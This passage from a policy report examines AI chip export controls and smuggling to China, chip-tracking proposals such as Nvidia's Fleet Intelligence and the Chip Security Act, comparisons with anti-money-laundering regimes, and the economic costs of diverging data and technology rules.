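|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Inspection, registry and signal delay | Replicas, stolen keys, chips not yet installed | Fairly high when combined |
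| Who rents it? | Ownership checks and billing records | Hidden owners and indirect customers | Moderate |
| What does it compute? | Usage records and workload classifiers | Different uses can look alike | Low |

The November rule partly avoids the last question, because its main limit is on computing power, which a data centre can count. But the exclusion for recommender systems and the licence requirement for customers that train models on a restricted company's behalf both depend on what the chips compute.

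### Estimates of smuggling

Researchers disagree about how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Two of the estimates below are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total speed as the smuggled chips.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| An analyst at ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
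| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. One starts with alleged cases of diversion and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

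The first method's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming half of that reached China, the true total would be about 176,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, and 1.4 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in that range plausible.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court has established either figure. The three estimates are also less independent than they seem, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS method. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is strong, but these totals are too uncertain to show whether enforcement is improving.

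Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller numbers for chip smuggling. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case about smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from that case as having reached China.

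In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that about $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that by November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

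### The Megaspeed investigations

The Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation in November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean officers also interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive during their inspection in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement.

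The suspicion rests partly on press reports, quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. The June inspection could not settle the matter because it took place in Singapore, and most of the chips in question had gone to Malaysia.

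Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's processors, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (Tom's Hardware).

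Malaysian customs records may provide better evidence. Speedmatrix could import AI chips without a permit, but since July 2025 companies have needed one to send American AI chips out of the country. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix a permit and is checking with customs for re-exports. If the chips left Malaysia after the permit rule took effect, Speedmatrix broke Malaysian law regardless of where they went.

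The case also raises doubts about relying on a seller's records. Two House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. According to Denar.mk's *Нови проблеми Nvidia*, BIS says it follows the rules in every case, and Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance.

### Nvidia's location software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States specialising in AI chip rental must install its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia already required this of Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official partners. The software runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to a service that Nvidia operates. It can also confirm the identity of newer chips cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

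Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, but Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed penalties for customers that refuse to cooperate. The software should help honest companies prove where their chips are, but it will do less to find chips whose owners never install it, unless Nvidia or BIS follows up on every chip that fails to report.

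### The Chip Security Act

Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Like the MATCH Act, it is due to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass.

The committee text gave Commerce up to a year to introduce the requirement and let it choose the method, such as signal-delay checks or on-site audits. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the bill did not require a remote off-switch and that Commerce could waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

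The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though Nvidia has yet to show that the system works against a determined smuggler.

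Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. An owner who knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

Congress is also considering rewards for informants, who may know about hidden owners and false records that no location check would reveal. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, passed by the Senate, that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips.

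### Privacy, security and trust abroad

Monitoring creates risks for honest chip owners too. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the checking, how the checkers would protect the information and whether the process would expose trade secrets. A competitor that obtained a record of how heavily a company uses its chips could tell when that company is training a new model. Software that reports from thousands of servers also gives hackers another target.

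Foreign buyers may worry that Washington could use the same connection to disable their chips. Beijing, which has already complained about the H20, could cite an American tracking requirement as another reason to favor domestic chips. Nvidia says its processors have no remote off-switch or built-in tracker, and it publishes the code that runs on customers' servers, so outsiders can examine part of the system.

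A signal-delay check needs only a chip's identity and the time it takes to reply. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on use, temperature and power, which helps operators find faults but is not needed to locate a chip. Nvidia could address part of the privacy objection by letting customers send only the location data.

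## Computing power and money as regulated inputs

AI developers need money to buy or rent chips, and governments had policed the movement of money across borders for decades before they restricted AI chips. Supporters of regulating computing power argue that chips are unusually easy to control. Comparing chips with money shows which parts of that argument are correct.

### Four properties of chips, applied to money

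Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make computing power practical to regulate. It is detectable, because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users. It is also quantifiable, and it comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced ones.

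The paper rates computing power "high" on all four properties. It rates data "low" for detectability and supplier concentration, and human talent "low" for quantifiability. The comparison leaves out money, which fits the four properties better than data or talent does.

| Property | AI chips | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power | Bank payments leave records, cash mostly does not |
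| Excludable | The holder can cut off a user | A bank can freeze an account, but other money can replace it |
| Quantifiable | Number and speed are measurable | Exact to the cent |
| Few suppliers | One or a few companies dominate each main step | Thousands of banks create it, though a few large ones handle most dollar payments |

Money in a bank is at least as easy to measure as computing power, and a bank can freeze it within minutes. The clearest advantage of regulating chips is that they have few suppliers, but Ansari warns that chipmaking could become less concentrated in about the time it would take to develop and install monitoring hardware.

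### Lending, copying and ageing

Money is more interchangeable than chips. If an American bank refuses a Chinese developer a $10 million loan, $10 million from another lender pays the same bills. A developer that cannot buy H100s can use weaker chips, but it needs more of them, as well as more electricity and engineering work.

Banks also create money when they lend. When a bank makes a $10 million loan, it credits the borrower's account with a deposit that did not exist before. Interest rates and capital rules limit this lending, but creating the deposit takes only a bookkeeping entry. An H100 chip has to be manufactured and cannot be copied like a data file. A cloud company could sell the same hour on a chip to two customers, but the chip could not serve both at full speed.

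Chips lose value much faster than money, and unused computing time cannot be saved at all. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing performance a dollar buys doubles roughly every two to two and a half years. At the slower rate, a new chip offers four times as much performance per dollar after five years, so an old one would be worth about a quarter of its original price even if it still worked perfectly. Cash would lose about 14% of its buying power over the same period at 3% inflation. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international reserve of chips that governments could release gradually to control the pace of AI progress, but they warn that the stored chips would lose value.

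A ban on chip sales can become more restrictive as the buyer's existing chips age, provided the buyer cannot replace them, whereas a ban on lending weakens as soon as the borrower finds another lender.

### How governments police money

Suppose a reseller in Penang, Malaysia, owes a Taiwanese company $3 million for AI servers. Before opening the reseller's account, its Malaysian bank had to establish who owned the reseller and what business it did. The bank must also watch for payments that do not fit that business. If the reseller has two employees and almost no earlier sales, the bank may send a suspicious-transaction report to Malaysia's financial intelligence unit, but it must not warn the reseller.

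Under the "travel rule", banks send the payer's and recipient's names and account details along with the payment. The international standard requires this for cross-border transfers above $1,000 or €1,000, and the American rule starts at $3,000. If police in Taiwan later investigate the supplier, they can see who paid it without first asking Malaysia.

The payment is in dollars, so it will probably pass through New York. Most foreign banks hold dollars in accounts at large American banks, known as correspondent banks. One correspondent deducts the payment from the Malaysian bank's account, and another adds it to the Taiwanese bank's account. Both correspondents must check the payment against US sanctions lists.

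This arrangement gives the US government power over banks with no branch in the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Latvian bank ABLV off from correspondent accounts. Although the proposal had no legal force yet, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the bank was heading for liquidation. Data centres that depend on American chips face a similar threat if they defy the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

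The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the common standards. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, and assessors from other governments review each country's laws and how well they work. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and agrees an action plan with each. A separate "black list" includes Iran and North Korea.

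FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks charge more or ask more questions when they deal with a country it has listed. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Regulators also have to address new forms of money. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and people can send them without a bank. In April 2026, the US Treasury proposed anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties for the companies that issue them, citing the risk that criminals could misuse the tokens (Federal Register, 2026). In June, five agencies proposed customer identification rules for the same companies (Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

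### How much illicit money authorities catch

In the best-known global estimate, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime calculated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that EU countries froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policy deprived criminals of less than 0.1% of their income worldwide, while compliance cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered.

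These percentages are rough because nobody can count criminal income directly. The UN office combined older studies, many of them from a few rich countries, and estimated that 2.1% to 4% of world GDP was available for laundering. Many governments also publish incomplete seizure figures.

Seizures are also an imperfect measure of success. They leave out crimes that bank checks deterred and convictions that relied on payment records, and they include money found through police work that had nothing to do with banks. The estimates therefore can't show how much the checks achieve, though they do suggest that good records alone recover little. American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and Europol found in 2017 that EU authorities investigated only about a tenth of the reports they received.

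Estimates of chip smuggling are not directly comparable, because they measure the smuggling that investigators discover, and many of those chips have already reached China.

### US limits on investment in Chinese AI

The United States also regulates money as an input to AI. Since January 2025, US rules have banned some American investments in Chinese technology companies and required investors to report others. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* stresses the "intangible benefits" of American investment, such as prestige, management help, and access to talent and more funding. Those benefits are harder to replace than the money, because Chinese developers can also raise funds at home.

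For AI companies, the rules depend on what a model is for and how many operations its training took. Models for certain purposes, such as military use or mass surveillance, are off limits at any size. For other models, these thresholds apply:

| Operations used in training | Rule for the investor | Approximate training time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | Notify the Treasury | 3 days |
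| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited | 1 month |
| More than 10²⁵ | Prohibited | 10 months |

The times assume that the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

Suppose a Californian fund wants to invest $10 million in a private company in Shenzhen. If the company trained its chatbot with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the fund can invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. If training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the investment is illegal. If it invested anyway, the fund could face a civil penalty of $20 million, twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could make it sell its stake. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, the fund could buy ordinary shares, because publicly traded securities are exempt.

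The Treasury does not review deals in advance. The fund has to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", but it may have only the company's own figure for how much computing power the training used. Ansari finds that AI rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Regulators cannot measure the computing behind a finished model as easily as they can measure a chip's speed.

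The amount of computing a model needs is also an imperfect guide to what it can do. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations. A similar Chinese model would fall below every threshold in the investment rules.

#### The proposal to drop the thresholds

In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to abandon these thresholds and ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's argument that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can currently distinguish advanced models. Developers can now improve models in other ways, such as using synthetic data and applying new techniques after initial training, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*.

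The ban would also cover companies that build products on someone else's model. A Chinese company that only used a ready-made AI system internally, for non-commercial purposes, would not count as a developer. The proposal is open for comment until 7 December, and the law requires final rules by March 2027.

According to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), the ban would mainly affect private and venture investment because listed shares would stay exempt. The proposal would also exempt bank lending. Both exemptions fit the Treasury's concern about intangible benefits, because a small shareholder or an ordinary lender rarely helps to run a company. But they would still let American money support Chinese AI.

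Less than a month after the Treasury proposed to drop its computing thresholds, BIS adopted a computing threshold in its remote-access rule, which BIS said the Treasury had helped to write. The two decisions are compatible because BIS counts the chips a customer can use and does not judge the resulting model.

The investment programme is small. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The low number could mean that the rules deterred investors, few deals qualified or some investors failed to report. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and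 Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

European or Gulf investors can also replace American ones. The current rules let the Treasury exempt some deals involving countries that run comparable programmes, which gives allies a reason to adopt their own.

### Whether chips are easier to monitor

The Penang reseller's $3 million payment leaves records at several banks even if nobody suspects anything, because a bank payment cannot happen without a ledger entry. The servers leave records with their manufacturer and with customs. But if the reseller then sells them for cash to a buyer across town, the only record of that sale may be its own invoice, which it can destroy. The chips work equally well for whoever has them, whether or not the sale was recorded.

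Bank records can be misleading because a launderer can hide behind a shell company or invent an invoice for goods that never existed. An inspector who doubts a chip record, however, can visit the data centre and count the machines. Chips are therefore easier to monitor than money once they are running in large clusters, but harder to follow as they change hands.

Rented computing power is closer to a financial service than to a shipment. The customer opens an account and the provider measures its use, but no goods are delivered. Customers can also split their rentals between providers, much as bank customers might split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold in the United States, a crime called structuring. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres gets about 33 million TPP in total but appears to stay below the American limit of 12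 million at each one.

Separate banks may also miss the connection between a customer's payments, but they all report to the same national agency, which can combine the reports. Cloud companies in different countries have no such shared agency. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would show a customer's pattern of use at one provider but not across several.

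Banks must check almost every account holder, including people with very little money. Cloud regulators have an advantage because they could require checks on a narrower group of customers. Heim and colleagues suggest checking only direct buyers of large amounts of computing power, which would barely affect ordinary users' privacy.

### Singapore's invoices and deliveries

Revenue from chip sales can be recorded in one country while most of the chips go elsewhere, as in Singapore. In February 2025, Singapore's government told parliament that Nvidia had attributed 22% of its quarterly revenue to the country, but that deliveries there accounted for less than 1%. Both figures cover August to October 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Buys Only Small Amount of Nvidia Chips, Official Says* (2025).

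Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of the company's worldwide revenue. If all those products were also billed there, less than a twentieth of the value billed in Singapore was delivered there.

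Neither figure is a share of chips, because Nvidia also sells other products and its chips vary greatly in price. The Straits Times nevertheless reported in November 2026 that 1% of the chips were "used" in Singapore. The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* keeps the original definition. Deliveries do not reliably show where chips are used, because a buyer can re-export a chip, and some chips may arrive inside servers that Nvidia sold to a manufacturer elsewhere.

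The gap is not in itself evidence of smuggling. According to an Nvidia filing quoted by Wccftech, US-based customers placed over 99% of the orders for controlled data-centre products billed to Singapore in the first half of Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year. But a US-based customer can be a server maker that sells to someone else, such as Supermicro, which supplied Megaspeed, so the figure does not establish the article's conclusion that chips could not be going from Singapore to China.

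Nvidia has since stopped reporting revenue by billing location. Its latest annual figures, reproduced in *Segment Information*, group revenue by where customers are headquartered and don't list Singapore separately. All countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together account for 2% of revenue. Singapore's share fell from 22% to at most 2%, largely because Nvidia changed its method. None of the three measures shows where the chips are now.

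### A common standard for computing power

Finance has common rules that most governments accept, as well as American sanctions that work through the dollar. The chip controls resemble the sanctions, but computing power has no equivalent of the common rules.

Whether a rule has been agreed internationally affects how much help Washington gets in enforcing it. Singapore applies multilateral export controls but not unilateral US ones. It has accepted the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering and enforces them under its own law. In a case that began in 2023, its police seized or froze assets worth about S$3 billion. If governments agreed on customer checks for large computing clusters, Singapore could enforce those in the same way.

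Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a much more ambitious system that could stop dangerous AI training runs worldwide in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It would combine a chip registry, customer checks and audits, and it draws partly on rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. They acknowledge that the political will and some of the technology may not exist yet.

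Governments could borrow FATF's procedures without going that far. The BIS licence requirement for five countries already has an effect similar to grey-listing, because it applies to honest and dishonest companies alike. But a country on the grey list has an action plan and can leave once assessors confirm that it has completed the plan. The United Arab Emirates joined the list in March 2022 and left in February 2024. BIS has given Singapore and Malaysia no comparable public plan. The United States could publish one with its allies, whether or not China took part.

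A worldwide standard would be much harder to agree on. China and the United States belong to FATF because both want to stop fraud and drug money. They share no such aim for advanced chips, since the American controls are mainly meant to limit China's access. They might still agree on rules against theft, false customs declarations or criminal use of large clusters.

The United States also needs international agreement less for controlling chips than finance ministries do for stopping money laundering. Finance ministries need one another's help because a launderer can look for a careless bank in any country. Advanced AI chips have few sellers, and the United States can regulate most of them directly. This concentration makes chips easier to control, but it also gives the United States less reason to want a common standard, even though it is the country best placed to create one.

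Peer review is also slow. FATF's current round of country reviews follows a six-year cycle. Sastry and colleagues found that the computing power used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would double twelve times between reviews, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. Any agreed threshold would need updating much more often than every six years.

Even a well-established standard can be poorly applied. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it assessed had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, but that many struggled to put them into practice effectively. Some banks have also responded to the rules by closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer companies, because checking them costs more than their business is worth. For the same reason, a data centre could turn away every customer with a Chinese shareholder, including those the American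 rule allows it to serve.

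## What drives the rules apart or together, and what divergence costs

Since 2022, national rules on chips and data have converged in some ways and diverged in others. Singapore now helps American officials inspect chips on its territory, while China has adopted American export control techniques in rules aimed partly at the United States. Researchers offer several explanations for these shifts, and each depends on assumptions that can be checked.

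### Following the strictest rule

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in the EU has to meet EU standards there, and may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe. This assumes that the EU market is too valuable to leave, that the EU's rule is the strictest, and that the company cannot easily separate its European business from the rest. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, applies the idea to AI. The EU has few leading AI companies, but it uses access to its market to spread its legal standards.

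OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) includes a business survey that partly supports the assumption about separation. About 70% of respondents said that separating data by type or by country of origin would be costly. A company that finds separation costly might give Brazilian customers the same right to delete their data as it gives French customers. Transfers are easier to treat separately. For example, Japan's supplementary rules cover only data from the EU, and cloud companies sell European regions as a distinct product.

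The argument also holds only if complying with the strictest rule satisfies all the others. If one country lets a shop keep addresses for three years and another for one year, deleting them after a year satisfies both. But a data centre that drops a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules may break Chinese law, in which case no stricter standard would satisfy both governments.

The Brussels effect would look weaker if more companies ran separate European versions of their products, or if the EU relaxed its rules to keep up with other markets. Some of the GDPR amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would ease companies' duties, so they may be an early example of such relaxation.

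### Terms set by bottleneck suppliers

A government can also impose terms if its companies sell something that buyers cannot get elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how concentrated the market is at each step of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and three companies with equal shares score about 3,333. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

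High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, scores 4,174 because only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it. AI model developers score about 500, but more than 5,000 when the paper groups them by country. A customer who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could turn to many other developers, but most of the leading ones were subject to one of two governments.

Supplier power has changed what companies do more than what governments agree to. Malaysia promised to keep blacklisted companies out of its data centres, but Singapore still declines to enforce unilateral American controls, and the Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. The argument would fail if buyers rejected American terms and bought enough chips elsewhere, but few can do that yet.

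### Shared risks

Governments may agree on a standard without pressure if the same behaviour harms them all and none can prevent it alone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University applies this to "compute havens", countries that might attract risky AI development with weak rules, as tax havens attract profits. Countries with strict rules would then have a reason to want a common minimum standard.

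Paterson (2026) argues in *AI as a Trade Weapon in the Great Power Contest* that competition between the great powers makes cooperation on global AI rules nearly impossible. But the United States and the Soviet Union, also rivals, both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China would reach a similar agreement on AI only if some danger worried them more than each other's progress.

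### Dependence as a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Global networks often run through a few hubs, such as the New York banks that clear dollar payments. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. The theory assumes that the state can command the companies at the hub and that others cannot quickly bypass the hub. American chip controls fit the theory well.

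Other states can do the same. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) argues that the United States is starting to experience what it has long done to others. China's rare-earth controls are the clearest case. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that the usual focus in assessing AI competition overstates US strength, and proposes also counting raw materials, components, networks and consumer devices. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, questions whether controls on China will be as powerful as their advocates expect.

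If each side can seriously harm the other, both may hold back. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) argue that mutual vulnerability now prevents further decoupling, much as nuclear deterrence prevents war. The remote-access rule of November contradicts the claim that it prevents all further decoupling, though neither government has used its full power. Epoch AI estimates that the vulnerability is unequal, with China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

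Weymouth argues that rules diverge because a handful of companies control advanced chips, cloud computing and leading models, and governments restrict exports, ban foreign platforms and form alliances to regain control. This explanation fits Sweden's position better than America's, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed.

### Substitutes

Export controls give the target a reason to make its own version of what it can no longer buy. These substitutes defeat the controls only if the target can make enough of them soon enough, and China is still far from doing so with AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei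 cannot get foreign memory chips. McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up and that the controls should stay.

Critics of the controls also assume that China would buy American chips if it could. The Institute for Progress (IFP) replies that Beijing is likely to create demand for Chinese chips anyway, for example by restricting imports. Beijing's limits on the H200 support that view. If IFP is right, selling China more chips would do little to slow its search for substitutes.

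DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If the model performs close to the leading American models, it would add early evidence that export controls speed up China's switch to domestic chips, though it would not prove that China could make enough of them to meet demand.

### Courts and elections

International arrangements often rest on domestic decisions that a later judge or president can reverse. Examples include the two annulled EU–US data arrangements, the tariff ruling that undercut US agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

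These reversals do not always drive rules apart. Brussels and Washington negotiated a replacement for each annulled data arrangement, and many allies welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule. Courts and elections therefore explain why rules are unstable better than why they diverge. Even the link to instability would have less support if the Data Privacy Framework survived both its current appeal and a change of American president.

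### Where the computing power is

Several of these arguments depend on how unevenly computing power is spread. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the electrical capacity of data centres built for AI at 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, with 67% in the United States. Published plans would raise the total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI has traced chips through customs records, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them.

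| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power capacity of AI data centres | 2030 | 73% | 5% |
| Computing power, by the country where chips ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing power, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share was 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The power figures cover only plans that companies have disclosed, so they may understate China's share. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. The market is even more concentrated by supplier, since Nvidia sells most AI chips.

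None of the estimates shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a system's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent many of the systems remotely. The American share therefore includes work for foreign customers, and the Chinese share excludes computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad.

### Counting data restrictions

Counts of data-localisation laws depend on the definition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes most such laws, counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. OECD researchers found 100 measures in 40 countries in early 2023. Their count is lower because they included only explicit requirements to keep data in the country, while the think tank also included transfer rules strict enough to have a similar effect.

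Both series show an increase, but a count gives the same weight to a minor bookkeeping rule and a ban covering every industry. Sweden requires companies to keep accounting records in the country for seven years, which barely affects an AI service. A government can also relax a law without changing the count, as China did when it eased its transfer rules considerably in March 2024.

Localisation laws are also a poor measure of privacy regulation. According to the OECD/WTO report, only 14% of them directly target personal data. Many cover payments, telecommunications or cloud computing, often so that national regulators can access the records.

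### What fragmented data rules might cost

The same report estimates the cost of divergence in three steps. Its economists first used trade statistics to estimate how much restrictions on digital trade raise the cost of exporting. They then asked companies how much safeguards increase costs and how much extra they might sell because customers trust them more. Finally, they put both effects into a model of the world economy. The OECD gives these results for four hypothetical worlds:

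| Rules on sending data abroad | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No country has any | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Every country allows transfers with safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival blocs require case-by-case approval for transfers to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Every country requires such approval for all transfers | −8.45% | −4.53% |

A loss of 0.94% would be a little over $1 trillion a year at the current size of the world economy. High-income countries would lose about 0.9% of GDP. Lower-middle-income countries would gain about 0.2%, because many of them belong to neither bloc and could keep exchanging data with both.

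In the same model, requiring local copies of data would change world GDP by less than 0.1% if companies could still send the data abroad. Combining local storage with a ban on transfers in finance, telecommunications and information technology would lower GDP by about 0.5%, so most of the loss comes from the ban.

The trust estimates rest on thin evidence. Only 85 businesses completed the questionnaire, in May and June 2022, and about a third could not say what transfer rules cost or gained them. Yet lost trust is why GDP falls in the model when every country abolishes its rules. Trade costs fall by 2.3% in that scenario, but customers' willingness to pay falls by 3.4%. If customers cared half as much, abolishing the rules might raise GDP. The report describes its scenarios as hypothetical and does not claim to measure the effect of current laws.

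The bloc scenario is also stricter than the US Data Security Program because the model requires approval for all data sent to the other bloc.

### Losses from technology blocs

Studies of a wider split find larger losses. In 2022 the economists Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modelled a world divided into eastern and western blocs. Welfare, a measure of how much people can consume, fell by as much as 12% in some regions. Poorer regions lost most, because in this model companies learn new techniques from the goods they import. Without this learning, the losses were much smaller.

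The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2023 that splitting world trade could cost between 0.2% and 7% of global GDP. Adding a technological split could raise the loss to 8–12% in some countries. The wide range reflects different assumptions about how severe the split would be and how easily companies could find new suppliers.

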